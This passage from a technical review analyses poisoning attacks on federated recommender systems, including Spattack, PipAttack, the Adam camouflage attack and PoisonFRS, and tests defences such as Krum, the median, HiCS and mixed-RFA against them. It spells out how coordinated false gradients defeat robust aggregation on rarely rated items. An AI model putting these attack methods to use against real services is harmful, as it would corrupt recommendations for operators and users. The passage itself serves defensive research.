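Suppose 20 of the 3,753 Steam users send an update for a game. If the server counts the other 3,733 as zeros, the median is zero in every coordinate, and so is a trimmed mean that removes 10% from each end. Krum also returns zero, because the zero vectors are identical. The game's embedding would never change, even if every client were honest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* has the server treat a missing vector as zero, which is sensible when every worker should reply, but here it keeps the embeddings of rarely rated items from being updated.

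Applying Krum to whole uploads doesn't solve the problem, because the server would train only the items in the one upload Krum selects, about 62 of 5,134 on Steam. Krum would also tend to favour the upload with the smallest norm, often from a client with little data, because when two clients' items don't overlap, the squared distance between their uploads is the sum of their squared norms.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on sparse aggregation, therefore apply each rule separately to every item:

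v_j ← v_j − η · AGR(the updates that clients sent for item j),

where AGR is the aggregation rule. Honest training now works, but an item's protection depends on how many honest clients update it. In the earlier example, the median of five honest and two false updates was (0.60, 0.20). If only the first two honest clients had updated the item, the median would have been (−1.6, −0.9), and with only the first it would have been (−4, −2).

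### How many false updates an item can withstand

With mean aggregation, one malicious client that knows the honest gradients for an item can cancel them. In the example, sending (−4, −2) does this, so either of the two malicious clients alone could have stopped the item's training. A client that does this for every item stops the model from learning.

For a robust rule with breakdown point a, suppose an item receives d honest updates and m false ones. The false share is m / (d + m), and the rule fails when this exceeds a, which is the same as

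d < ((1 − a) / a) · m.

For the median, a is one half, so the rule fails on items with fewer than m honest updates. Rules with lower breakdown points need more:

| Rule | Honest updates needed against 197 false ones |
|---|---|
| Median | 198 |
| Krum | 200 |
| Bulyan | 594 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 1,773 |

The number 197 comes from Zhang and colleagues' Steam example, in which an attacker adds 197 fake accounts to the 3,753 real users. Only 5% of all clients are then malicious, but each item can receive up to 197 false updates, and 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. The median can therefore fail on almost the whole catalogue, even though the malicious fraction is a tenth of the median's nominal breakdown point. The average game has 22 interactions. If only those 22 owners update it honestly and all 197 fake accounts send false updates, 90% of its updates are false.

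This count slightly understates the number of honest updates, because clients also send updates for the unchosen items they sample. If they sample one unchosen item for each chosen one, that adds about 22 honest updates per game, so a game with 180 owners would probably be safe by a small margin. The conclusion hardly changes, because games average 22 interactions, so at most 13% of them can have 175 or more.

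Zhang and colleagues generalise the example by assuming that item popularity follows a power law, in which the share of items with x interactions is C·x^(−b). The share of items on which the rule can fail is then at least

1 − (C / (b − 1)) · (((1 − a) / a) · m)^(1 − b).

For example, a curve that starts at one interaction and puts 97% of items below 200 interactions has b ≈ 1.66. On that curve, about 91% of items fall below 37 interactions, the number of malicious clients in a 1% attack on Steam. An attacker with a fifth of the accounts would still outnumber the honest clients on nine items in ten.

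### Spattack and its four variants

Spattack, an untargeted attack by Zhang and colleagues, exploits this weakness. Its variants differ in what the attacker knows and how many items each malicious client may poison.

| Variant | Knows the honest gradients | Items per client | Vector sent for an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-D | Yes | All | Negative of the honest sum, divided by m |
| O-S | Yes | Limited | The same, on sampled items |
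| L-D | No | All | Random noise, identical for all malicious clients |
| L-S | No | Limited | The same, on sampled items |

The O variants are a coordinated form of gradient reversal. The m false updates together cancel the honest ones, so the mean of all the updates is zero. The median does worse on an item with fewer than m honest updates, because it returns the false vector, which is a small step in the wrong direction.

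In the S variants, each client may update as many items as the most active honest client, which is a generous limit. The attacker samples popular items more often, so items with more honest updates also receive more false ones.

The L variants work because identical vectors form a majority, whatever their direction. However, the length of these vectors makes them easy to notice. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 32 coordinates, which gives a length of about 5.7, whereas user embeddings start with a length of about 0.06. Early in training, the false vectors are therefore about a hundred times as long as the longest possible honest gradient for one pair.

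Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on matrix factorisation with 3% malicious clients and no defence. They ranked each user's withheld item against 100 random items the user had not chosen, so random guessing gives an HR@5 of 0.05. The last column shows results for the strongest competing attack, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, in which malicious clients reverse and scale the average honest gradient before sending it.

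| HR@5 | No attack | L-S | L-D | O-S | O-D | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.251 | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.312 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.283 |
| Steam | 0.573 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.028 |

The falls ranged from 47% to 98% across all the accuracy measures. On the film data, Spattack was far stronger than the other attacks, including FedAttack, which lowered HR@5 by no more than 2%. But on Steam, the best of the other attacks did more damage than three of the four Spattack variants, so the claim that Spattack significantly outperforms earlier attacks is only partly true. Several results on Steam are below 0.05, so the model ranked users' real choices lower than guessing would have.

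Yan and colleagues (2025) also call their attack *Spattack*, but it targets user subgroups. It separates the target group from other users and aligns the promoted item with items that interest the group. A result for "Spattack" is therefore ambiguous without the paper or the attack's objective.

### Spattack against robust rules

The next table shows HR@5 under O-D, the variant with the most knowledge and no limit on items. Zhang and colleagues report each result as a percentage change from the same rule's result without an attack, and the "no attack" figures for the four robust rules are calculated from those percentages.

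| Rule | MovieLens-1M, no attack | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | Steam, no attack | 1% malicious | 3% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Norm clipping | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Krum | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

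Even without an attack, some aggregation rules reduce accuracy much more than others. The median barely lowers HR@5 on MovieLens-1M but halves it on Steam, where each item has fewer updates. The trimmed mean has little effect on either dataset, while Krum loses about a quarter of the accuracy on MovieLens-1M and more than half on Steam. These different starting points make percentage falls under attack misleading on their own. With 1% malicious clients on Steam, the trimmed mean still gives more accurate recommendations than the median, even though its accuracy falls by 65% and the median's by 38%.

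At 3%, the median, trimmed mean and Krum all do worse than the undefended mean on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with FedGNN, a recommender built on a graph neural network. They suggest that the median selects the false gradient for most items, whereas the mean dilutes it with honest ones.

Norm clipping behaves differently, probably because O-D splits the cancellation evenly among the malicious clients. Each false vector is the sum of the d honest gradients divided by m, the number of malicious clients. If the honest gradients point the same way, each false vector is about d/m times as long as an average honest gradient. With 1% malicious clients, d/m is about 4.4 for the average film in MovieLens-1M (270 interactions and 61 malicious clients), so clipping can remove most of the false vector. On Steam, d/m is about 0.6, so the false vectors are too short to clip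 and the cancellation succeeds.

The same ratio helps explain the results for random noise. With 5% malicious clients under L-D, clipping limited the fall in HR@5 to 8% on MovieLens-1M, where malicious clients outnumber the average film's raters by 1.2 to 1. On Steam, where the ratio is about 9 to 1, accuracy fell by 97%. Clipping shortens each false vector, but on Steam 197 short vectors in the same direction still outweigh 22 honest ones.

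Zhang and colleagues did not test the trimmed mean or Krum against the S variants, which represent limited attackers, because both rules assume a fixed number of false updates per item and the S variants send a different number for each. A real operator faces the same difficulty, since knowing what fraction of all clients is malicious does not give the right setting for any one item.

### PipAttack against Bulyan and the trimmed mean

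For targeted attacks, the relevant count is the number of honest updates for the target item. In the PipAttack paper, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against Bulyan and the trimmed mean separately, on MovieLens-1M with 20% malicious clients. ER@5 stayed at 1 under both rules, meaning every user still had the target item in their top five recommendations. They explain that these rules aim to keep the model converging, and their attack does not prevent convergence.

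The choice of target may also explain why these rules failed. The target was the least popular film. The server selected about 604 clients per round, of whom about 121 would be malicious. Honest clients sampled four unchosen films for every chosen one, so roughly 19% of the 483 honest clients, or about 90, would send an update for the target. If the server aggregated updates item by item, about 57% of the target's updates were false, which is more than any of these rules can withstand.

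The result shows that Bulyan and the trimmed mean fail to protect an obscure item against a large attack. It does not show whether they also fail when the target is popular or when only 1% of clients are malicious. Anyone who tests a targeted attack under a robust rule, including PoisonFRS under the median, should report how many honest updates the target received.

### What robust rules still protect

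Against a few malicious clients, robust rules make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of O-D attackers on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, and measured HR@10:

| Malicious clients | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 29 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 49 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

One attacker reduced the undefended model to random guessing (an HR@10 of 0.10), while the model using the median lost less than 1% of its accuracy. With the median, comparable damage required between 30 and 49 accounts instead of one. This matters if the operator can make accounts hard to create.

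Robust averages protect popular items best. On Steam, the 3% of games with more than 200 interactions account for at least 27% of all interactions, and 197 attackers cannot outnumber the honest clients on any of these games, so they cannot control the median. A competitor would therefore need many more accounts to demote a best-seller by corrupting its embedding than to promote an unknown game. Weights in a shared neural network receive updates from every selected client, so the ordinary breakdown points apply to them, though the clients' different tastes still violate Krum's assumptions.

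However, a best-seller whose own embedding is intact can still fall in the ranking if the attacker raises the scores of thousands of obscure games. This may be why HR@5 on Steam fell to 0.03 under the median with 5% malicious clients, even though the most popular games were still safe from a false majority.

On this evidence, norm clipping is a reasonable first choice for a catalogue like MovieLens-1M, where the average film has hundreds of ratings, because it reduces accuracy only slightly and was the most robust rule at 3%. None of the five rules that Zhang and colleagues compared protected Steam at that level. They leave a robust rule for rarely rated items to future work, and protecting those items is the main problem for rules made specifically for recommenders.

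## Filtering clients by gradient when they train with Adam

The aggregation rules in the last section compare gradients, but in some federated recommenders each client takes the training step on its own device and uploads the new parameters instead. With plain gradient descent, the server can still recover the gradient, because subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives −η·g. With Adam, most of a client's step comes from the gradients of earlier rounds, so the server can infer little about the client's current gradient from the new parameters. Chen and colleagues designed their 2020 defence against gradient reversal for this case.

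They chose Adam because plain gradient descent converges slowly and performs poorly on sparse data. Their recommender, FISM, stores two embeddings for each item. The first is used to score the item, and the second to describe the people who have rated it. A user's embedding is the average of the second embeddings of the items they have rated. Clients therefore train only shared parameters, and a false update to one item also changes the embedding of everyone who has rated it.

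### Two running averages

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. The first moment m averages recent gradients, and the second moment v averages their squares. In Chen and colleagues' system, the server sends both to the selected clients along with the parameters. From these shared values, written m̄, v̄ and θ̄, a client with gradient g computes

m = 0.9·m̄ + 0.1·g

v = 0.999·v̄ + 0.001·g²

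θ = θ̄ − η·m / √v.

The decay rates, 0.9 and 0.999, make m an average over roughly the last ten rounds and v an average over roughly the last thousand. The full formula also corrects for the averages starting at zero, by a factor that is the same for every client. The client returns m, v and θ, and the server averages each across clients, giving more weight to those with more training data.

Suppose m̄ and v̄ are both 1 for some parameter. An honest client computes a gradient of 0.5, and a Byzantine client with the same data flips the sign to get −0.5.

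| | Honest client | Reversing client |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First moment m | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Second moment v | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Step m / √v | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The two clients have opposite gradients but move the parameter in the same direction by nearly the same amount. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues used, the two updated values differ by only 0.0001.

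The server can undo the mixing. It knows m̄, because it sent it out, so it can solve the first formula for the gradient:

g = (m − 0.9·m̄) / 0.1.

For the honest client this gives (0.95 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.5, and for the other (0.85 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −0.5.

### What a filter sees in the parameters

Chen and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model with 58 benign and 32 Byzantine clients and plotted every client's gradients and parameters in two dimensions after the 24th round. The two groups were easier to tell apart by their gradients than by their parameters.

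They explain this by the earlier gradients that the parameters accumulate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a filter such as Krum compares clients with one another, and the inherited part of the step is the same for all of them. It cancels when the server subtracts one client's parameters from another's. As long as g is small enough to leave v almost unchanged, the steps of clients i and j differ by

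0.1·(g_i − g_j) / √v̄.

For a single parameter, this is the gradient difference times a constant, so Krum would select the same client either way.

The division by √v̄ matters when there are many parameters. Suppose two clients' gradients differ by 0.1 on a popular item's parameter, where v̄ is 1, and by 0.01 on a rarely rated item's parameter, where v̄ is 0.0001. Their steps then differ by 0.01 on the popular item and by 0.1 on the rare one. A filter that compares parameters is thus heavily influenced by rarely rated items, on which honest clients have little in common. This is probably the main reason gradients separate the groups better than parameters do.

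It also means that the problem does not affect every optimiser with momentum, contrary to what Chen and colleagues claim. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum keeps a running sum of gradients but does not divide by √v. According to the equations in their appendix, the distance between two clients' parameters is therefore exactly η times the distance between their gradients. Krum should make the same choice whether it compares parameters or gradients, so recovering the gradient does not help.

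### The camouflage attack

A Byzantine client that trains with Adam can also hide on purpose. In what Chen and colleagues call a camouflage attack, it returns exactly the parameters an honest client would have returned, but computes them from a different gradient. This can work because a larger gradient has two opposite effects on the step: it raises m, which lengthens the step, and it raises v, which shortens it. For example, with m̄ = 1 and v̄ = 0.02:

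| | Honest client | Camouflaged client |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| First moment m | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Second moment v | 0.020 | 0.076 |
| Step m / √v | 5.98 | 5.98 |

The false gradient has the opposite sign to the true one and is fifteen times as large, but inspecting the parameters cannot reveal it. The attack also leaves this round's parameters the same as they would have been without it. It does harm only through Adam's running averages, which the server sends to every client in the next round.

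Chen and colleagues assume that the client follows Adam's formulas, because a server could otherwise expose it by recomputing them. The client therefore cannot pair honest parameters with arbitrary averages. For each parameter, at most one other gradient gives the same value as the honest one, and sometimes none does. In the earlier example, with both averages at 1 and an honest gradient of 0.5, the paper's formula returns −20.3, which produces a step of −0.95 instead of 0.95. Camouflage would be possible in that example only if the honest gradient were above 51. It becomes easier when m̄ is large compared with √v̄, as happens early in training or when a rarely updated item suddenly receives many updates in the same direction.

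Chen and colleagues argue that it hardly matters if some parameters have no alternative gradient, because a model has so many parameters. Each parameter with an alternative doubles the number of disguises, so an attacker will almost always find some. But the attacker must keep the honest gradient for the remaining parameters, which may include those the attacker most wants to change. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 40% of clients used the disguise furthest from their honest gradient, and the undefended recommender became less accurate.

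### The remedy

The defence adds two steps to each round:

1. The server sends m̄, v̄ and θ̄ to a random set of clients.
2. Each client computes its gradient and returns m, v and θ.
3. The server recovers each client's gradient from m.
4. It applies Krum's distance test to the recovered gradients and discards the clients that fail.
5. It averages m, v and θ over the remaining clients.

The server could use any other filter in place of Krum. With Krum, the third step is not strictly necessary. All clients start from the same m̄, so the distance between two clients' first moments is exactly a tenth of the distance between their gradients, and running Krum on the first moments would give the same result. The recovered gradient is more useful to a filter that works item by item, because Adam moves an item's embedding even on a client that has no data for it, and only the gradient shows which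 items the client trained.

Whichever way it does this, the server needs each client's own first moment, so the defence is incompatible with secure aggregation, which hides individual uploads. The defence also relies on each client taking a single step per round. If a client took five steps before replying, the server could recover only a weighted sum of the five gradients.

The same formulas allow a simpler design. The server already holds m̄, v̄ and θ̄, so a client could send only g, which is a third of the data, and the server could calculate the rest. Malicious clients would then be unable to camouflage anything. Most of the attacks described earlier assume that clients upload gradients in this way, and in such systems Chen and colleagues' defence would add nothing to Krum.

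### Adam on the client or on the server

The damage from reversal also depends on where Adam runs. Suppose all honest clients keep computing the same gradient g and 40% of clients reverse it, so the mean gradient is 0.2g.

| | Average of m | Average of v | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | g | g² | 1 |
| 40% reversed, clients run Adam | 0.2g | g² | 0.2 |
| 40% reversed, server runs Adam on the mean | 0.2g | 0.04g² | 1 |

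When the clients run Adam, they square their gradients before the server averages them. Squaring removes the sign, so v stays the same while m shrinks, and the model learns at a fifth of its normal speed. If the server instead runs Adam on the mean gradient, m and √v shrink together and the model keeps its full speed. Real gradients are noisy, though, and Adam would amplify the noise too, so the attack would still do some harm.

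Server-side Adam can make the attack worse once malicious clients reverse the sign of the mean gradient. If 10 clients in 100 send −9.5·g and the rest send g, the mean is −0.05g. Plain gradient descent would then climb the loss very slowly, while Adam would climb it at full speed. Finding little damage below this threshold therefore doesn't mean that the damage just above it will be small.

### What the resilience theorem proves

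Chen and colleagues point out that earlier definitions of Byzantine resilience restrict only the clients' parameters. Their own definition also covers the running averages. A defence is Adam-Byzantine resilient if, for a given number of rounds T, there are constants C_m, C_v and C_θ such that

Σ |m_i − m_j| ≤ C_m, Σ |v_i − v_j| ≤ C_v and Σ |θ_i − θ_j| ≤ C_θ,

where each sum runs over all rounds up to T, all accepted clients i and all benign clients j.

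It makes sense to include the averages because a client whose own step looks harmless can still slow training. Suppose m̄ and v̄ are 1, 99 clients send a gradient of 1, and one client sends 1,000. That client's step is only about 3.2 times as long as the others', but its second moment is 1,001, which raises v̄ to 11. Once the first moment has settled again, after some tens of rounds, this parameter learns at about a third of its normal speed. The excess in v̄ takes almost 700 rounds to fall by half.

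Theorem 1 states that the defence is Adam-Byzantine resilient under three conditions:

- No gradient, honest or false, is longer than some maximum.
- After some round, every component of v̄ stays above a fixed positive number.
- The sum of the distances |g_i − g_j| between accepted and benign gradients, over the same rounds and clients, is below a constant C_g.

In the proof, the first moments differ by 0.1 times the gradient difference, and the second moments differ by 0.001 times the difference of the squared gradients. If both differences are small and v̄ is not close to zero, the steps are also similar.

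The last condition assumes that the filter accepts only gradients close to honest ones, which is the claim a reader would most want to see proved. The theorem shows that if the gradients are close, so is everything Adam computes from them. It does not show that Krum keeps the accepted gradients close to honest ones, least of all when users have different tastes.

The definition is also weak. If no gradient is longer than g_max, no two gradients can be more than 2·g_max apart. If the server accepts a clients per round and b clients per round are benign, the sum of distances over T rounds is at most 2·g_max·T·a·b, which is a constant for fixed T. The last condition therefore follows from the first, even for a server that accepts every client. But if the constants had to hold for every T, hardly any system could meet the definition. Two honest clients whose gradients always stay 0.1 apart would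 add 0.1 to the sum every round, so it would eventually exceed any constant.

The condition on v̄ is a problem for rarely rated items. When nobody updates an item, its v̄ shrinks by 0.1% per round and falls to 37% of its starting value after a thousand rounds. The theorem's bound on the parameters grows as v̄ approaches zero, so the bound is loosest for rarely rated items, which most need protection.

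### The experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on music, film and research-article data. The server selected 1% of clients in each round. The last column of the table is calculated from these numbers. It gives the share of rounds in which the server would select more Byzantine clients than Krum can handle, if 40% of all clients are Byzantine and the server selects at random.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Clients per round | Rounds beyond Krum's limit |
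|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 9 | 52% |
| Last.fm | 1,892 | 17,632 | 19 | 33% |
| Citeulike-a | 5,551 | 16,980 | 56 | 13% |
| Citeulike-t | 7,947 | 25,975 | 79 | 6% |

Each client trained on 80% of its data. Accuracy was Precision@K for K from 1 to 5, which is the share of a user's top K recommendations that appear in the withheld 20%. Only benign clients counted towards this score. Without an attack, the FISM recommender was more accurate than federated matrix factorisation on all four datasets.

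In the attack, 20%, 30% or 40% of clients reversed their gradients without scaling them and used the result to calculate m, v and θ. The comparison included an undefended server and three earlier parameter-based defences: Krum, RFA and a trimmed mean. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The trimmed mean discarded clients whose whole parameter vector was unusually long or short, unlike the coordinate-wise rule in the last section. Reversal hardly changes the vector's length, so this rule will rarely discard the malicious clients.

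The new defence had the highest precision on all four datasets and at all three fractions of malicious clients, averaged over five runs. The largest gain Chen and colleagues cite is on Last.fm with 40% Byzantine clients, where Precision@1 was 33.7% higher than with the best earlier defence. This is presumably a relative gain, which would raise a precision of 0.15 to 0.20. Filtering by gradient outperformed Krum on parameters on every dataset, and this comparison is the most informative because the two defences differ only in what they filter by.

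These results are more surprising because, by the table's calculation, Krum's guarantee fails in about half of all rounds on MovieLens-100K at 40%. A filter can evidently be useful without a guarantee if it removes more Byzantine than benign clients in most rounds. An operator with a similar system could make the filter more reliable with little overhead by selecting more clients per round.

The loss function may also have helped. The squared distance between two gradients a and b is

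|a|² + |b|² − 2·a·b,

and reversing b changes only the sign of the last term. If two clients have no items in common, a·b is zero and a reversed gradient is exactly as far away as an honest one. Chen and colleagues' loss pairs each rated item with every unrated one, so any two clients share almost the whole catalogue and the filter has plenty to compare. In a system that samples one unchosen item for each chosen one, two clients may share only a few items. Krum would then find reversal much harder to detect.

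The attack was also easy for Krum to filter out, because the Byzantine clients neither scaled nor coordinated their gradients. Xie and colleagues had already shown that Krum can select small reversed updates that are similar to one another, and recovering the gradient does not prevent this.

Chen and colleagues left the camouflage attack out of the comparison because the earlier defences examine only parameters and so could not detect it. This leaves the new defence without a published result against the attack that motivated it, although it is a fair reason not to test the earlier defences. An attacker using camouflage would know that the gradient must pass Krum, and could choose which parameters to disguise so that the total distance stays small. Anyone who adopts the method should first test it against the camouflage attack. Chen and colleagues also left targeted attacks to future work.

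### Momentum that exposes attackers

In Chen and colleagues' account, the gradients of earlier rounds give a Byzantine client cover. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use earlier gradients to expose one. The two findings are compatible because the averages are different. In the recommender, every client starts from the group's average, and its own contribution counts for a tenth. In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, each worker keeps an average of its own gradients,

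m_i ← β·m_i + (1 − β)·g_i,

and sends that to the server, which applies a robust rule.

Averaging gradients over rounds helps against attackers who make a small false change in every round, because it reduces the honest workers' noise but keeps the attacker's bias. Suppose honest gradients for some parameter average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a Byzantine worker always sends −0.3. In a single round, the gap of 0.6 is hard to distinguish from noise. With β = 0.9, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.23, so the gap is 2.6 standard deviations. With β = 0.99, it is more than eight.

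Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that some kind of memory is necessary. Their result covers every method whose output would stay the same if the workers swapped identities between rounds, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. For any such method there are training problems on which it never gets closer to the optimum than an error of the order of

δσ² / μ,

where δ is the malicious fraction, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. Chen and colleagues' filter belongs to this class. It carries averages from round to round, but they are averages over all accepted clients, and the server keeps no record of any one of them.

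With each worker's own momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient instead shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ)),

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of workers. With 25 workers and δ = 0.1, training needs about 3.5 times as many rounds as it would without attackers, but it does converge. The rule they recommend, centred clipping, limits how far each update may lie from the previous round's result, whereas ordinary norm clipping limits its distance from zero. Their guarantee for it covers malicious fractions up to 10%.

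They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most of the attacks, and eleven were Byzantine in Xie and colleagues' attack, which sends small reversed updates. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules they tried, including Krum and the median. Centred clipping performed best in almost every experiment.

This method is hard to use in a recommender because of its assumptions. The set of Byzantine workers must stay the same, because no method can converge if attackers can change identity every round. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is difficult for a service that anyone can join. Workers must also take part often. If the server selects 1% of clients per round, a client needs about a thousand rounds to contribute ten gradients, and by then the model has changed since the older ones were computed.

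Finally, the method treats differences between honest workers as noise that averages out. A user with unusual taste sends unusual gradients in every round, and momentum would make that user stand out as clearly as an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues call such differences an open challenge. They also show that robust rules can ignore a minority even when nobody attacks. On handwritten-digit data where each digit was half as common as the one before, the median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data made up by the two most common digits.

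### Later evidence on Krum in recommenders

No other group appears to have published a test of Chen and colleagues' method, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of Krum on clients' updates. In their work on sparse aggregation, Zhang and colleagues applied robust rules to each item's gradients separately and report that a few malicious clients can break such defences. In their worst case, the attackers know every honest gradient and work together. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that a Krum filter can help when 40% of clients reverse their gradients without coordinating, but it does show that access to gradients is not sufficient for a defence to work.

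*Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022) tested MultiKrum, which averages several accepted updates, with 5% malicious clients. MultiKrum alone evidently did not prevent all of the damage, because adding a check designed for item embeddings significantly improved its resistance to the paper's own attack. The check also helped against FedAttack and two other attacks. *UA-FedRec* (2022) also tested MultiKrum against an untargeted attack on news recommendation.

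There are stronger signs that defences can make targeted attacks worse. The PIECK paper by Zhang and colleagues found that some existing defences left the target item with a higher exposure rate than no defence at all. A Krum filter could have this effect if the malicious clients all push one item in the same direction. Their gradients would then lie close together, so Krum would accept them and discard honest clients whose tastes differ.

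## Defences designed for recommenders

Rules that compare clients' updates fail when most of the updates for an item are false, and attackers usually promote items that receive few updates from honest clients. Researchers have therefore designed defences specifically for recommenders. Some act on the updates that reach the server, and others act on the item embeddings or the accounts.

### HiCS: limiting how far an item can move

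Yuan and colleagues published a defence called HiCS together with their PSMU attack. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It shortens each client's upload of item gradients to a total length of at most 1.
2. It adds the shortened gradients to a memory bank, which keeps a running sum for every item.
3. It selects the 10% of items with the longest sums and resets those sums to zero in the bank.
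4. It shortens any selected sum that is longer than the average of the selected sums, then updates the model.

The other 90% of items keep their embeddings, and their gradient sums stay in the bank. A few malicious clients need several rounds to build up a large sum, during which honest gradients can dilute it. A rarely rated item receives few honest gradients, so Yuan and colleagues added the last step.

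Suppose the server selects 371 films, a tenth of MovieLens-1M. The sum of the clients' vectors has length 0.5 for 370 of them. For the target film, 60 malicious clients (1% of all clients) have each added a vector of length 1 in the same direction, giving a sum of length 60. The average length across the 371 films is then 0.66, and the server shortens the target's sum to that limit. With 604 malicious clients, the limit would be 2.13, because the target's own sum raises the average.

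Yuan and colleagues tested PSMU against parts of HiCS, using two recommenders (NCF and LightGCN) on film and music data. The table shows the highest ER@5 during training, as a range where the four combinations of recommender and data differed.

| Defence | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
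| All four steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the final step made a difference against the larger attacks. The first step may even help an attacker who concentrates on one item. A PSMU client with one target can put all of its upload's length of 1 into that item. An honest client in the MovieLens test trains on about 660 films, so if it has to shorten its upload to length 1 and spreads it evenly across them, each film gets 0.04. One malicious client then has as much influence on the target film as 26 honest ones.

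HiCS does not protect the weights of a shared neural network, because Yuan and colleagues expect gradients from the many honest clients to outweigh the false ones. When 0.1% of clients were malicious, HiCS reduced A-hum's exposure to zero.

They report HiCS's effect on accuracy only in plots, which show no loss of HR@20. Accuracy rose on the music data, which they attribute to less overfitting, but it was very low to begin with. The median and an item-by-item version of Krum lowered accuracy in all four combinations. The trimmed mean did as well as HiCS on the film data but reduced accuracy on the music data.

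### PoisonFRS against HiCS

HiCS did less well in a test in an appendix to the PoisonFRS paper. With 0.05% fake users and HiCS in place, Yin and colleagues still got their target item into the top five recommendations of 74% of users on Yelp and at least 98% on the other three datasets. HiCS clearly weakened PoisonFRS in only one case, the MovieLens dataset with 10 million ratings and 0.03% fake users, where exposure fell from 0.99 to 0.38.

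On Yelp, HiCS also made FedRecAttack more effective:

| Fake users | PoisonFRS, plain average | PoisonFRS, HiCS | FedRecAttack, plain average | FedRecAttack, HiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 0.5% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

One possible reason is that HiCS also holds back honest updates, including those that would lift competing items above the target. On Steam, the effect of HiCS depended on the percentage of fake users. At 0.1%, it cut FedRecAttack's exposure from 0.91 to 0.28, but at 0.5%, exposure was 0.93 with HiCS and 0.89 without it.

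The two papers probably disagree about HiCS partly because it limits how far an item's embedding can move in each round, not where it ends up. In Yuan and colleagues' plots, the attack begins at the eighth epoch and training ends after at most about 25. PoisonFRS had 250 rounds to move its target to a fixed destination. If the limit allows a step of 0.05 per round, the target can move up to 12.5 over those rounds.

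The two groups may also have tested different versions of HiCS. Yin and colleagues' description begins with the memory bank and does not mention the limit on each client's upload. Without that limit, a single fake user could send a vector long enough to put the target in the top 10% immediately. Yin and colleagues' results also do not test HiCS's original claim, because PSMU reached no users in their experiments even without a defence.

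### mixed-RFA: part mean, part geometric median

Qin, Luo and Chu (2025), in *DARTS*, combine their attack on sequential recommenders with a defence called mixed-RFA. Like RFA, it starts from the geometric median. They say that this rule often makes recommendations considerably worse, because it gives too little weight to informative updates from users with unusual tastes. They therefore blend it with the ordinary mean:

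v = λ · mean + (1 − λ) · geometric median, with λ = 0.3.

If the mean's weight λ is above zero, a single client can push the mixed-RFA result as far as it likes by sending a long enough vector, so the method has a breakdown point of zero. In the earlier example with five honest updates and two false ones of (−4, −2), the geometric median is about (0.61, 0.25) and the blend is (0.25, 0.09). The blend points in the right direction but is only about a third as long as the honest mean, (0.80, 0.40). If the two malicious clients send (−8, −4) instead, the geometric median hardly changes, but the blend becomes (−0.09, −0.08) and the item moves in the wrong direction. Limiting the length of updates would bound each client's influence.

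DARTS does not deliberately exploit the weakness, and mixed-RFA stopped the attack when very few clients were malicious. The table shows ER@5 for the sequential recommender SASRec.

| Malicious clients | MovieLens-1M, no defence | MovieLens-1M, mixed-RFA | Steam, no defence | Steam, mixed-RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

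On MovieLens, the defence worked against three malicious clients and failed completely against twelve. On Steam, with 0.1% of clients malicious, the result depended on the length of the recommendation list. The target item was in the top five for 6% of users, the top ten for 44% and the top 20 for 97%. Adversarial training, an existing defence for centralised sequential recommenders, had almost no effect in the same tests.

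The size of the improvement is uncertain because Qin and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the undefended system. For 0.05% malicious clients on MovieLens, ER@5 is 0.97 in the defence experiment but 0.67 in their main comparison of attacks. They also do not report accuracy under mixed-RFA, although the mean was added to preserve it. An operator would need to measure accuracy before choosing λ.

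### ClusterAttack and UNION

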